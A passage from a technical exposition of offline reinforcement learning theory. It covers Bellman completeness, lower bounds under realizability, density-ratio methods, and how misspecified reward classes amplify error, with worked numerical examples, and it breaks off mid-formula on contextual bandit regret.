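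Coverage also changes, because a policy now affects which states occur as well as which actions follow. C(π) therefore compares how often π visits a state and takes a given action there with how often that state-action pair appears in the log.

### What Bellman completeness requires

The best-known way to estimate a value function is fitted Q, which repeats regression. It starts from a function f₀ in a class F. Each round fits a new member of F to the targets r + γ · f(s′, π), where f is the result of the previous round. If f₀ is zero everywhere, the targets in the first round are the logged rewards, so that round is ordinary reward regression.

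With unlimited data, the ideal result of a round is one exact Bellman step:

(Tf)(s, a) = r*(s, a) + γ · average of f(s′, π) over the next states s′

For every round to be a well-specified regression, F must contain Tf whenever it contains f, a condition called Bellman completeness. If F contains the zero function, completeness implies that F contains r*, because T0 = r*. F must then contain Tr*, the total over two steps, and so on for any number of steps. All linear classes and full tables contain the zero function, as does a neural network whose last layer can have zero weights. A class without the zero function can be complete and still lack r*. For example, the class whose only member is Q^π is complete, since a Bellman step leaves Q^π unchanged.

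A class can contain both r* and the true value function without being complete. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fitted Q can diverge even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a realizable linear class with one weight. In a two-state example, state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. Let F consist of the functions with f(1) = w and f(2) = 2w. The true reward and the true value function are both zero, so F contains both. With γ = 0.9, one Bellman step turns (w, 2w) into (1.8w, 1.8w), which is outside F unless w = 0. If the two states are equally common in the log, the closest member of F has weight 1.08w. If the weight starts at 1, it therefore grows by 8% a round, to about 2,200 after 100 rounds. Starting at w = 0 would hide the problem here, but only because every reward is zero.

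The same example shows that adding a function to a class can break completeness, because the class must also contain the result of a Bellman step from the new function. The class that contains only the zero function is complete, since a Bellman step from zero returns the reward, which is zero. If the function (1, 2) is added, the class must also contain (1.8, 1.8), which it doesn't. Adding functions can't break realizability, because the functions already in the class remain there. Expanding the class to a full table restores completeness, but a table is useless when there are too many states.

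### Why regression on the Bellman equation goes wrong

Noise can affect which f in F has the smallest average of (f(s, a) − r − γ · f(s′, π))², so minimizing this average isn't a reliable way to avoid repeated rounds. The noise includes the value that f assigns to a random next state, so its size depends on f. In one-step reward regression, the noise adds the same amount to every candidate's loss and doesn't affect the choice.

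Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to a win worth 1 or a loss worth 0, with no discounting, and the log contains the three states equally often. The true values are 0.5 for the starting state, 1 for the win and 0 for the loss. If we compare each state's value with the observed reward plus the value of the next state, the mean squared error is 0.25 in the starting state and zero in the other two. Keeping 0.5 for the starting state but predicting 5/6 for the win and 1/6 for the loss gives errors of 1/9, 1/36 and 1/36, which total 0.167. The wrong function has the lower total error even with unlimited data, because its values vary less between the possible next states.

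Drawing two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, but a log normally has only one. The standard fix is to subtract the smallest loss that any function in a chosen class achieves when predicting r + γ · f(s′, π). If the class contains Tf, the difference estimates the squared Bellman error, the average of (f − Tf)² over the log. The class must therefore contain Tf for every candidate f. If F is used as this class, the requirement is Bellman completeness again.

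With completeness, the familiar kind of guarantee returns. Up to a constant, Jiang and Xie bound the error in the estimated value of a policy π by

1/(1 − γ)² · √( C(π) · log(|F|/δ) / n )

The square root is the same as in the one-step bound. With γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 100, while the total reward can reach 10. The learner can also still use pessimism, by scoring each policy at its lowest value over a confidence set of functions in F with a small estimated Bellman error. Jiang and Xie show that this version needs completeness only for the policy the learner wants to compete with. For the other candidate policies, F only needs to contain their value functions, because the true value function then stays in the confidence set.

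### Classes of rewards and transitions

A model-based learner estimates the reward and the dynamics separately, using a reward class R and a class P of candidate transition rules, each giving the probability of every next state. It fits r̂ from R by regression and chooses P̂ from P by maximum likelihood, which selects the rule under which the logged transitions are most probable. If P contains the true rule, the average squared distance between P̂ and the truth on the log falls in proportion to log(|P|/δ)/n, just as the squared error of r̂ does when R contains r*.

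The learner then computes the value function Q̂ that π would have in the fitted model. Its Bellman error in the real environment is at most

|r̂(s, a) − r*(s, a)| + γ/(1 − γ) · (distance between P̂ and the true rule at s, a)

Jiang and Xie derive the transition term and treat the reward as known. They remark that learning the reward takes only a standard regression. Once the Bellman error is small on the logged data, the coverage argument works as before. For someone who already has a reward class, this is the most direct extension of the one-step guarantee. Repeated rounds cause no problem, and enlarging the class can't make realizability fail. However, P̂ has to predict the whole next state, including details that don't affect any reward.

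Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* that assuming realizable models is stronger than assuming completeness. Suppose an analyst has a class of a million models, each specifying both the reward and the transitions. The analyst can list the value function of π in each model, then apply every model's Bellman step to every function on the list. This gives at most 10¹² more functions, which can serve as the separate class for the subtraction. The logarithm of the class size at most doubles, so the number of records needed remains manageable.

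A similar construction works for linear classes. If the reward and the transition probabilities are both weighted sums of the same known features of the state and action, a Bellman step from any function gives another weighted sum of those features, so the linear class is complete. This construction explicitly assumes that the reward is linear in those features.

### A correct value class and good coverage are not enough

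For one step, a class containing r* and a log with good coverage are sufficient. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the analogous conditions for many steps, a class containing Q* and a log that covers every policy, are not sufficient. This confirmed a conjecture from 2019.

In the construction, only the first action matters. Action 1 leads to a state W that gives a reward of 3γ/8 at every step from then on. Action 2 leads to one of a very large number of middle states, and from there either to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or to Y, which gives no reward. Action 2 is better if the chance of reaching X is 1/2 and worse if it is 1/4, so the learner only has to tell these two cases apart.

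The difficulty comes from the middle states in the log. Action 2 leads only to a subset of them, which Foster and colleagues call planted. The log contains planted and unplanted states in proportion to their numbers, but doesn't label which are planted. No policy reaches the unplanted states, which lead to Y or to a further state, Z.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
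| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Logged middle states followed by X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The overall frequencies of X, Y and Z are the same in both cases. The reward in Z would distinguish the cases, but the log has no records of Z. The coverage coefficient is still at most 16 for every policy, because no policy reaches Z. The only remaining way to tell the cases apart is to find out which middle states are planted. The records help with this only when the same middle state appears more than once, which rarely happens in a short log drawn from an enormous number of states.

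The value class needs only two functions, one for each case, to contain Q^π for every policy π. Within each case, planted and unplanted states have the same value, since 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The value function therefore doesn't depend on which states are planted or on the policy. A reward class of two functions, which differ only in Z, also contains r*.

Foster and colleagues show that, with S states, no algorithm can reliably distinguish the cases from fewer than about S^(1/3)/20 records. For 10¹⁵ states, that is about 5,000 records. With fewer records, the learner's average loss is at least a quarter of the gap between the two actions in at least one environment in the family. The number of records needed grows without limit as S grows, whereas a one-step learner choosing between two reward functions with C = 16 needs a number that doesn't depend on S. A learner allowed to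 experiment could easily distinguish the cases by trying action 2 repeatedly and counting how often it reached X.

Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for logs that come from running policies, which contain only states that some policy can reach. The required number of records is at least of the order of the smallest of three quantities: S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). This is a real barrier when the horizon is long and coverage is poor, but a much weaker one for good logs. The second quantity is only 4 at C = 64 and does not reach about a million until C = 640.

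The construction also shows what the stronger assumptions add. Applying the Bellman step of Case 2 to the value function of Case 1 gives planted states three times the value of unplanted ones. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted subset, so log|F| would grow in proportion to the number of states. The learner would again need more records as S grew, but the size of the class would now account for the increase.

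### When realizability is enough, and at what price

That lower bound depends on random transitions. Foster and colleagues note that when transitions are deterministic, realizability and coverage of all policies are enough for minimising the Bellman error to succeed, because the next state adds no noise to the target. When transitions are random, several papers recover a guarantee by adding something to these two conditions.

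#### Stronger coverage

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) assumes only that F contains Q*. Its algorithm compares the candidates two at a time. For each comparison, it rounds the values of both functions to a grid and groups the state-action pairs that share the same two rounded values. If values run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, there are at most about 10,000 groups, however many states there are. The functions that are constant on each group form a small class, which contains Q* up to rounding if either candidate is Q*.

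Averaging within groups can't enlarge the biggest difference between two functions, so the estimates converge under repeated Bellman steps on this class instead of growing by 8% a round. In each pairwise comparison, the algorithm measures how far a candidate moves under one such step, and it keeps the candidate whose largest movement is smallest. A comparison between two wrong functions may be meaningless, but every wrong function is also compared with Q*, and that comparison shows it is wrong.

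The guarantee requires a log that gives every action at least some fixed probability in every state. The log must also contain every possible next state often enough that the probability of reaching s′ from any state and action is at most a constant times the frequency of s′ in the log. The construction of Foster and colleagues violates this condition, since unplanted states lead to Z and the log omits Z. The number of records needed grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the shortfall as a fraction of the largest possible total reward. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many records, compared with four times at the usual 1/ε² rate. The algorithm also has to go through all pairs of functions, about 10¹² for a million functions. Xie and Jiang therefore see its practical use mainly in choosing among a short list of candidates, such as value functions from several training runs.

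#### A second class for density ratios

Another group of methods adds a class W that contains a density ratio, which gives how often a policy visits each state-action pair relative to how often the pair appears in the log. With one step, this ratio is π(a | x)/μ(a | x), which the analyst can calculate if the logging probabilities were recorded. With many steps, it also depends on how often the policy reaches each state, so the analyst has to assume a class for it. This assumption can be demanding, as the construction of Foster and colleagues again shows. The ratio for action 2 is zero on every unplanted state, so W would need a function for every possible planted subset.

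With a class W of weightings, the learner no longer has to square the Bellman error. If f is the true value function of π, then f(s, a) − r − γ · f(s′, π) averages to zero under any weighting of the logged states and actions. Weighting by the density ratio of π makes the log match the distribution of states and actions that π would visit. Jiang and Xie describe an estimator that picks the f in the function class F that minimizes the largest absolute weighted average over W. It estimates the value of π at the usual rate if F contains Q^π and W contains the density ratio of π.

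Using this estimator to choose among many policies would require realizability for all of them. Zhan and colleagues need it only for one value function and one density ratio. They use a linear program to solve directly for how often the best policy should visit each state and action. Without modification, this program can fail. In their counterexample, two actions in the first state are equally good, but one leads to a state where the learner must choose between two actions that never appear in the log, only one of which gives a reward. Even with unlimited data, the program does not distinguish the safe route from the risky one. To fix this, they add a penalty for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the log, which makes the best ratio unique.

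As a result, F and W have to contain the value function and the ratio of the penalised problem, not the original one. To come within ε of the best penalised policy, the learner needs a number of records that grows as 1/ε⁴. To come within ε of the truly optimal policy, it must shrink the penalty along with ε, and the number of records grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the shortfall requires 64 times as many. In return, the log has to cover only one good policy, though the simplest version of the result requires it to cover both the optimal and the penalised optimal policy. A variant that caps the ratio removes this extra requirement.

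Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, keep the original targets, Q* and the density ratio of the optimal policy. Their algorithm discards every function with a large weighted Bellman error, then chooses the remaining function with the lowest value in the starting state. This is enough to estimate the optimal policy's value at the usual 1/ε² rate, but it may not find a policy that achieves that value. A wrong function can pass every check while giving an action that is missing from the log the same value as the best action. A learner that then chooses the missing action ends up in states it has no data about.

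Chen and Jiang exclude such ties by assuming that the best action in every state beats the next best by at least a known gap, and dropping all functions with smaller gaps. Each disagreement between the learned and the optimal policy then raises the chosen function's starting value by at least the gap. The algorithm picks the lowest starting value, and a function that passes the checks can't be far off, so the two policies can rarely disagree. With H steps, their bound on the number of records is (H/gap)² times the bound for estimating the optimal return. For ten steps and a gap of 0.1, the factor is 10,000.

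#### Partial completeness

Zanette, in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, leaves the algorithm and the coverage condition alone and measures how badly completeness fails. For each f in the class, one Bellman step gives Tf, and some part of the difference f − Tf may be out of reach for every function in the class. Zanette's coefficient β is the largest such fraction:

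β = largest value, over f in F, of (distance from Tf to the nearest function in F) / (distance from f to Tf)

Distances are root-mean-square differences over the log. A complete class has β = 0, and β never exceeds 1 because f itself is in F. If F contains Q^π and β is below 1, the error of the estimated value is at most 1/(1 − β) times what it would be with completeness. At β = 0.7, this factor is about 3.3, so reaching the same accuracy could take about 11 times as many records. Earlier bounds added an error that more data could not remove.

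In the two-state example, β is about 0.976 for γ = 0.9, so the bound is finite but 42 times larger than with completeness. Minimising the corrected loss finds w = 0, the true value, while fitted Q diverges on the same log. Zanette states that fitted Q inherits the bound only if it converges, and that there may be no efficient algorithm for finding the good solution in general. If γ is 5/6 instead, the regression returns the function it started from for every w. Then β = 1, all members of the class fit equally well, and no amount of data can identify the true one. The theorem concerns the value of a single given policy, though Zanette expects the argument to extend to choosing a policy.

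### When the reward class is explicit

These results differ in whether they ask for a class that contains r* at all.

| Approach | What has to be in a class | Is r* in a class? | Main further condition | Growth in records as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step reward regression | r* | Yes, explicitly | Coverage | 1/ε² |
| Model-based | r*, unless it is known, and the transition rule | Yes, explicitly | Coverage | 1/ε² |
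| Bellman completeness | Every result of a Bellman step | Yes, if the class contains the zero function | Coverage | 1/ε² |
| Xie and Jiang | Q* | Not necessarily | Every possible next state is common enough in the log | 1/ε⁴ |
| Zhan and colleagues | Value function and density ratio of a penalised problem | Not necessarily | Coverage of one good policy | 1/ε⁶ |
| Chen and Jiang | Q* and the optimal policy's density ratio | Not necessarily | A clear best action in every state | 1/(ε² · gap²) |
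| Zanette | Q^π | Not necessarily | β below 1 | 1/(ε² · (1 − β)²) |

Methods that learn only value functions add the logged reward to their regression targets and never fit it separately. The theorem for such a method may not mention a reward class, but an analyst who relies on completeness with a linear class or a typical neural network has still assumed one. If fitted Q starts from zero and the network can't represent r*, the first round is a misspecified reward regression. If the analyst assumes only that Q* or Q^π is in the class, r* can be as irregular as in the example where every page is worth exactly 1, so checking whether a simple reward model fits the log would reveal little about whether that assumption holds.

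Learning from preference data again requires an explicit reward class, even in problems with many steps. A log of comparisons has no numerical rewards to put into r + γ · f(s′, π), so a learner that works with value functions first has to use a reward class to recover a reward from the comparisons.

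## Calculating the cost of a class that misses the true reward

The guarantees so far require a class that contains its target exactly. Suppose instead that no function in R equals r*, but some function f̄ in R is within ε_inf of it for every situation and action. In a one-step problem, with constants set to one and C bounding the coverage coefficient of every policy under consideration, the learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most about

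√( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ) + √C · ε_inf

The part containing n is the statistical error from the well-specified proof, and it shrinks as the number of logged records grows. The part containing ε_inf is a floor that more records do not lower. The table uses the earlier example with C = 10, a million functions and a target shortfall of 0.1.

| Misspecification level ε_inf | Floor | Records needed for a shortfall of 0.1 |
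|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 36,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.063 | 124,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.095 | 6,400,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | No number is enough |

As ε_inf increases, the requirement grows slowly at first and then very quickly, because the floor leaves less room for statistical error within the target. Above ε_inf = 0.1/√10, or about 0.032, the bound never reaches the target.

The floor appears because regression can no longer compare its candidates with r*. It still guarantees that the fitted function f̂ fits the log at least as well as f̄, whose average squared error is at most ε_inf². With unlimited data, the average squared error of f̂ on the log is therefore at most ε_inf² too. With n records, Amortila and colleagues bound it by

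3 · ε_inf² + 56 · log(|R|/δ) / (3n)

The coverage coefficient C then multiplies both terms, not just the statistical error as before. The class contains a function that avoids this factor, since f̄ has a squared error of at most ε_inf² under every policy, but regression may not return it. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for a harder problem, in which unrecorded factors distort the log. The bound multiplies a coefficient for the change of distribution by the sum of an approximation error and statistical terms. In a simulation, the researchers added a quadratic component to the reward that their function class could not represent. The average shortfall over 60 runs rose smoothly as the class's error grew. In a single problem, the shortfall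 can change much more abruptly, since a tiny difference in fit may decide which function the learner uses.

### How regression picks the worse function

Take the two-banner log again, with true click rates of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, and suppose R contains only two functions.

| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Average squared error on the log | Squared error if the site always shows B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
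| f1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| f2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0024 | 0.2401 |

Since f1 is off by 0.05 on each banner, ε_inf = 0.05. The other function, f2, is exact on A and off by 0.49 on B, but B makes up only 1% of the log. Its average squared error is 0.01 × 0.49² = 0.0024, slightly below f1's 0.0025. With unlimited data, regression therefore picks f2, and the shop switches to B and loses 0.3 clicks per visitor.

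More data makes this outcome more likely. With 10,000 logged visits, noise in the clicks outweighs the small difference in fit, and regression picks f2 about 56% of the time. This rises to about 93% with a million visits and close to 100% with ten million.

Amortila and colleagues use the same pattern to prove that the factor C can actually occur. In their construction, the true reward is 1/2 everywhere, and the new policy visits only a fraction 1/C of the logged situations. One candidate overestimates the reward by ε_inf everywhere. The other is exact outside that fraction and overestimates by slightly less than √C · ε_inf inside it. Regression picks the second candidate because it has the lower average squared error on the log, but its squared error under the new policy can be made arbitrarily close to C · ε_inf². Regression's upper bound has the same order, so a sharper analysis of plain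 regression could not remove the factor in general. The construction requires √C · ε_inf to be at most 1/2, and the two-banner example meets this limit exactly, since √100 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The loss in value can also approach the floor. If B's true click rate were 0.02, the same errors would give predictions of 0.07 under f1 and 0.51 under f2. Regression would again pick f2, which would rank B above A, and the shop would lose 0.48 clicks per visitor.

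With two banners, comparing f2's prediction of 0.69 with the logged click rate of 0.2 would reveal the mistake. Such a mistake is much harder to notice when the rare 1% consists of thousands of different situations, each with a single record.

### Pessimism needs a margin for misspecification

A pessimistic learner keeps every function whose loss is within some margin of the lowest. In the well-specified proof, that margin is 8 · log(|R|/δ)/(3n), which is about 0.001 for two functions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records. The expected losses of f1 and f2 differ by 0.0001, so the learner usually keeps both. The lowest value across the two functions is then 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B, so the learner correctly stays with A.

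At ten million records, the margin has shrunk to 0.000001, so the learner almost certainly discards f1 and keeps f2. Its lowest values are then f2's predictions, 0.50 for A and 0.69 for B, and it switches to B. A margin that vanishes as the log grows protects only against noise, not against the error from a class that misses the true reward.

Adding ε_inf² to the margin fixes the problem. With unlimited data, the loss of f̄ exceeds that of any other function by at most ε_inf², so f̄ always stays in the set. In the example, if the log is long enough, the learner keeps both functions and stays with A.

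The resulting guarantee follows from the earlier argument with f̄ in place of r*. No policy's lowest value can exceed its true value by more than ε_inf. Every function in the set has an average squared error of at most 2ε_inf² on the log, which gives

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ (1 + √(2 · C(π))) · ε_inf

for every policy π when data are unlimited. The floor against "always show A" is 0.12, because the log covers that policy well. Pessimism has restored the single-policy form of the guarantee, but C(π) still multiplies the misspecification.

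Suppose B is the better banner, with a true click rate of 0.9, and the class contains (0.55, 0.95) and (0.50, 0.41). The learner with the larger margin keeps both functions. Their lowest values are 0.50 for A and 0.41 for B, so the learner shows A forever and loses 0.4 clicks per visitor, even though one of the two functions is within 0.05 of the true rate for both banners.

The analyst also has to supply ε_inf. Too large a value keeps functions that fit the data badly, which lowers the estimates for rarely logged actions even further.

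### Changing the loss or averaging the candidates

Minimising the largest error instead of the average squared error would still lead the learner to pick f2. Although f1 has the smaller maximum error against the true click rates, the data record clicks, not rates. The largest gap between f1 and a recorded reward is 0.75, when a visitor clicks B. For f2 it is 0.69, when a visitor doesn't click B. Amortila and colleagues give a simpler example of this failure, in which the true mean is 1/4, rewards are 0 or 1, and a constant prediction of 1/2 has a smaller maximum error than the true mean. They expect the method to avoid amplification only under strong assumptions about the noise.

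Average absolute error is no better for this purpose. On the log it is 0.05 for f1 but only 0.0049 for f2, a much wider gap in favour of the wrong function. The choice of loss still matters when the distribution stays the same. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) constructs noiseless problems with two candidates in which squared-error regression picks the one with the larger average absolute error, and the ratio between the two errors can be arbitrarily large. If one function is wrong by 1 in one situation out of 10,000 and the other is wrong by 0.005 everywhere, squared error favours the second, though its average absolute error is 50 times larger. The function with the rare error may well be better for a learner that will act under the logging distribution, but a learner that will act under a different policy needs the one with small errors everywhere.

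Another option is to average functions, as Audibert's star algorithm does to improve regression with misspecified classes. In the two-function construction of Amortila and colleagues, the best mixture gives each function half the weight and has a squared error of (√C + 1)²/4 · ε_inf² under the new policy. At C = 100 this is about 30 · ε_inf² instead of 100 · ε_inf², but it still grows in proportion to C. On the two-banner log, the best mixture predicts 0.52 for A and 0.475 for B, so the shop keeps A, which happens to be right. If B's true click rate were 0.3 and both functions had the same errors, the mixture would predict 0.575 for B, and the shop would switch to B and lose 0.2 in click rate.

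### Comparing functions only where they disagree

f2 gets its advantage from the 99% of the log where it is slightly more accurate than f1. Amortila and colleagues propose a method, disagreement-based regression, that ignores such small advantages. It needs no information about the new policy, unlike methods that reweight the log.

The learner first sets a threshold τ, normally 3 · ε_inf. For every pair of functions f and g in R, it selects the records on which their predictions differ by at least τ. On those records it computes

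D(f, g) = (1/n) · sum of [ (f(x_i, a_i) − r_i)² − (g(x_i, a_i) − r_i)² ]

so D(f, g) is positive when f fits worse than g where they clearly disagree. The score of f is its largest D(f, g) over all g, and the learner returns the function with the lowest score. Subtracting the loss of g matters because each pair selects different records, some noisier than others.

On the two-banner log, with τ = 0.15, only the records of B count, because the functions differ by 0.44 on B and by 0.05 on A. On average, D(f1, f2) is 0.01 × (0.0025 − 0.2401) = −0.0024, and D(f2, f1) is +0.0024. Since D(f, f) is always zero, f1 scores 0 and f2 scores 0.0024. The learner therefore returns f1, which predicts 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B, and A is chosen. In a log with 100 showings of B, the learner would make the wrong choice only if more than 47 visitors clicked, when about 20 are expected. Ordinary regression on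 the same log makes the right choice only about half the time.

The method also works when B's true click rate is 0.9. The functions (0.55, 0.95) and (0.50, 0.41) differ enough only on B, where the accurate function fits the records better. A learner that acts on its predictions then switches to B, while the pessimistic learner stayed with A.

If a function f differs from f̄ by at least 2 · ε_inf on a record, then f is at least ε_inf away from r* there, because f̄ is within ε_inf of r*. So f can't be more accurate than f̄ on that record. Apart from noise, no function can therefore do better than f̄ in one of these comparisons, and the score of f̄ is close to zero.

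Amortila and colleagues next bound the noise by showing that, when τ is at least 3 · ε_inf, the variance of each term in the comparison with f̄ is at most 12 times its mean. Bernstein's inequality then gives an error that falls as 1/n, as in the well-specified case. Ordinary regression loses this property under misspecification.

Finally, the returned function f̂ scores no higher than f̄, so it can't be much worse than f̄ on the records where the two disagree. Everywhere else it is within 3 · ε_inf of f̄ and so within 4 · ε_inf of r*. Squaring this gives 16 · ε_inf², and the comparison with f̄ on the remaining records adds at most another ε_inf². Under any policy with coverage coefficient C, the average squared error of f̂ is at most

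17 · ε_inf² + (a constant) · C · log(|R|/δ)/n

C now multiplies only the term that shrinks to zero as the amount of logged data grows. If ε_inf = 0 and the learner chooses a small enough threshold, the bound has the usual rate for a well-specified class.

The theorem also limits the share of logged records on which the error of f̂ exceeds 4 · ε_inf, and this limit falls in proportion to 1/n. Regression has no such guarantee, however long the log is. The theorem's constants are conservative, though. In the two-banner example with δ = 0.05, the theorem needs about 98,000 records to guarantee that f2 is excluded, but the method almost always excludes it after 10,000.

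### What the constant 17 costs

With unlimited data, the squared error is at most C · ε_inf² for regression and at most 17 · ε_inf² for disagreement-based regression. Disagreement-based regression therefore has the better guarantee only when C exceeds 17. The table gives the corresponding floors on the error in a policy's estimated value for ε_inf = 0.02.

| C | Regression, √C · ε_inf | Disagreement-based regression, √17 · ε_inf |
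|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

In the example with C = 10 that opened this section, the new method has a worse guarantee than plain regression. Its guarantee is better for logs like that of the two banners, where C can reach 100. These are upper bounds, so the method may do better than 17 · ε_inf² in a particular problem. Setting τ = 2 · ε_inf lowers the constant to 10, but the statistical term then shrinks only as 1/√n. Amortila and colleagues do not know the best possible constant.

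The analyst doesn't have to know ε_inf. In a variant of the method, the learner tries a series of thresholds, each double the last, and for each one keeps all functions with a low score. It then finds the smallest threshold for which some function was kept at that threshold and at every larger one. Because f̄ is kept at all thresholds of at least 3 · ε_inf, the procedure does nearly as well as if it had known the right value, though the logarithm in the statistical term is slightly larger.

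Computation is a more serious obstacle. A class of a million functions has about 10¹² ordered pairs to compare. Using a neural network would require searching over its parameters, but records enter or leave the comparison abruptly as the predictions change, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be tractable and leave an efficient version as an open problem. For now, it is better suited to comparing a few fitted models than to training a single large one. The theorem also covers only finite classes, though Amortila and colleagues expect it to extend to infinite ones.

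### Misspecification over many steps

When actions affect later states, the same filter can be added to the method that estimates the Bellman error by subtraction. Amortila and colleagues compare a candidate f with another function g only on records where they differ by at least 3 · ε_inf.

Their theorem relaxes Bellman completeness. One exact Bellman step from any function in the class has to end within ε_inf of some function in the class, and at least one function must nearly reproduce itself after such a step. The log has to cover every policy that the class can generate, with coefficient C. Up to constants, the shortfall is then at most

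ε_inf/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) · √( C · log(|F|/δ) / n )

Without the filter, the corresponding floor is √C · ε_inf/(1 − γ). The constant again matters, since the proof gives a floor of 8 · ε_inf/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε_inf = 0.02, that floor is 1.6, when the largest possible total reward is 10.

Dropping approximate completeness makes the floor much higher. The pairwise method of Xie and Jiang only needs a function close to the optimal value function Q*. If the closest one is off by at most ε, their bound has a floor of

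(4 + 8√C) · ε/(1 − γ)²

where C is the coefficient from their stricter coverage condition. With C = 100, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, this comes to 168, far above the largest possible total. To bring the floor down to 1, the class would need a function within about 0.00012 of Q* everywhere.

### When amplification is unavoidable

Disagreement-based regression requires that some function in the class be accurate everywhere and that the log contain the new policy's actions often enough. If either condition fails, amplification can be unavoidable.

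If a class contains only f2, any method that must return a function from the class has to return f2. The average squared error of f2 is 0.0024 on the two-banner log, but it is a hundred times larger when the site always shows B. Measuring misspecification by the average over the log therefore understates the error when the site always shows B.

Suppose the class has a small ε_inf, but we measure coverage through the class instead of the density ratio. In the earlier dose example, the logged patients received one or two pills, and the class-based coverage number for three pills was 10. Let the true reward lie within ε_inf of some straight line, and suppose we know from the log that it is exactly 0.5 for both one and two pills. A line that is ε_inf too low at one pill and ε_inf too high at two reaches 0.5 + 3 · ε_inf at three pills, so the true reward there may be as high as 0.5 + 4 · ε_inf.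 Similarly, it may be as low as 0.5 − 4 · ε_inf. With ε_inf = 0.05, the reward for three pills could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

No method can narrow this range, because the log is the same in every case. At four pills, where the coverage number is 26, the uncertainty grows to 6 · ε_inf in each direction. The uncertainty grows roughly with the square root of the coverage number. Amortila and colleagues cite a lower bound of this form for many-step problems, where the error is of order ε_inf times the square root of a class-based coverage coefficient, even with unlimited data. Their own theorem does not contradict this bound, because the theorem applies only when the density ratio is bounded, and in the dose example that ratio is infinite.

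### The price of linear features

For linear classes, even a perfectly designed log leaves an amplification factor that depends on the number of features d. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study a learner that may query any action it likes and sees its reward without noise. The rewards lie within ε_inf of a linear function of the features. A classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows how to spread queries over actions so that the largest value of φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ, the coverage number from the dose example, is exactly d, the smallest value possible. With a nearly optimal design, the learner needs about 4d · log log d + 16 queries, and least squares then finds an action within

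2 · ε_inf · (1 + √(2d))

of the best. With 1,000 features, that means about 7,700 queries and a loss of at most 91 · ε_inf.

Demanding much more accuracy can require an impractical number of queries. Lattimore and colleagues show that, for some sets of d features, finding an action within 2 · ε_inf of the best takes at least ½ · exp((d − 1)/32) queries, which is about 2 × 10¹³ for 1,000 features.

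In the hard case, one action has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. In a space with many dimensions, each action can have a feature vector of length one that is almost at right angles to all the others. The linear function that uses the best action's vector as its weights then predicts exactly 1 for that action and nearly 0 for the rest. With about 11,000 features, a million actions can have vectors for which all these predictions are within 0.1 of the true rewards, so ε_inf is at most 0.1. But each action has a linear function that would fit equally well if that action were the best, and a query that returns 0 rules out little more than the action tried. The learner therefore has to try about half a million actions on average.

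A learner with a fixed log can't do better than one that chooses its own queries. Disagreement-based regression avoids the factor √d only if the log covers the actions themselves. If the log contains each of a million actions equally often, the method would find the one good action because the log already includes it. But C is then a million for a policy that always takes the same action, so the statistical term requires a number of records proportional to a million.

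This penalty does not arise when the learner only has to predict well on average under the distribution that produced the data. Lattimore and colleagues note that the squared error is then of order d/n + ε_inf², with no factor of d on the misspecification. Choosing an action is harder because overestimating the reward of even one action by a lot can lead the learner to choose it.

Adding features can therefore make a policy worse even with unlimited data. Going from 100 features to 400 doubles √d, so the worst-case floor rises unless the extra features at least halve ε_inf. In the well-specified theory, adding features only increases the number of records needed.

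Recent work suggests that this worst case is often too pessimistic for structured features. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) considers kernel regression, which uses infinitely many features but suppresses the less important ones with a penalty τ. The effective dimension is roughly the number of features that remain. For logs with independently drawn inputs, the paper bounds the amplification by the Lebesgue constant of the fitting procedure, which is the largest factor by which the procedure can increase the maximum size of a function. When no feature exceeds one in size, this constant is at most the square root of the effective dimension.

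The amplification factor is far smaller for some kernels. It grows only as log(1/τ) if the input is a single number drawn uniformly, the functions are periodic and the kernel gives higher frequencies less weight. If the effective dimension is 1/√τ and constants are set to one, reducing τ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the general bound on the amplification from about 32 to 1,000, but the logarithmic bound only from 14 to 28. Standard kernels on a bounded interval do not necessarily meet these conditions. Maran and Szepesvári suggest using periodic versions, which can be nearly identical to the standard kernels over the range of the data.

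### Learners that gather their own data

Much of the theory of misspecification concerns learners that choose actions and observe the results as they go. Their usual measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall over T decisions. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, prove that for linear rewards an algorithm can keep regret to about

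d · √T + ε · √d · T

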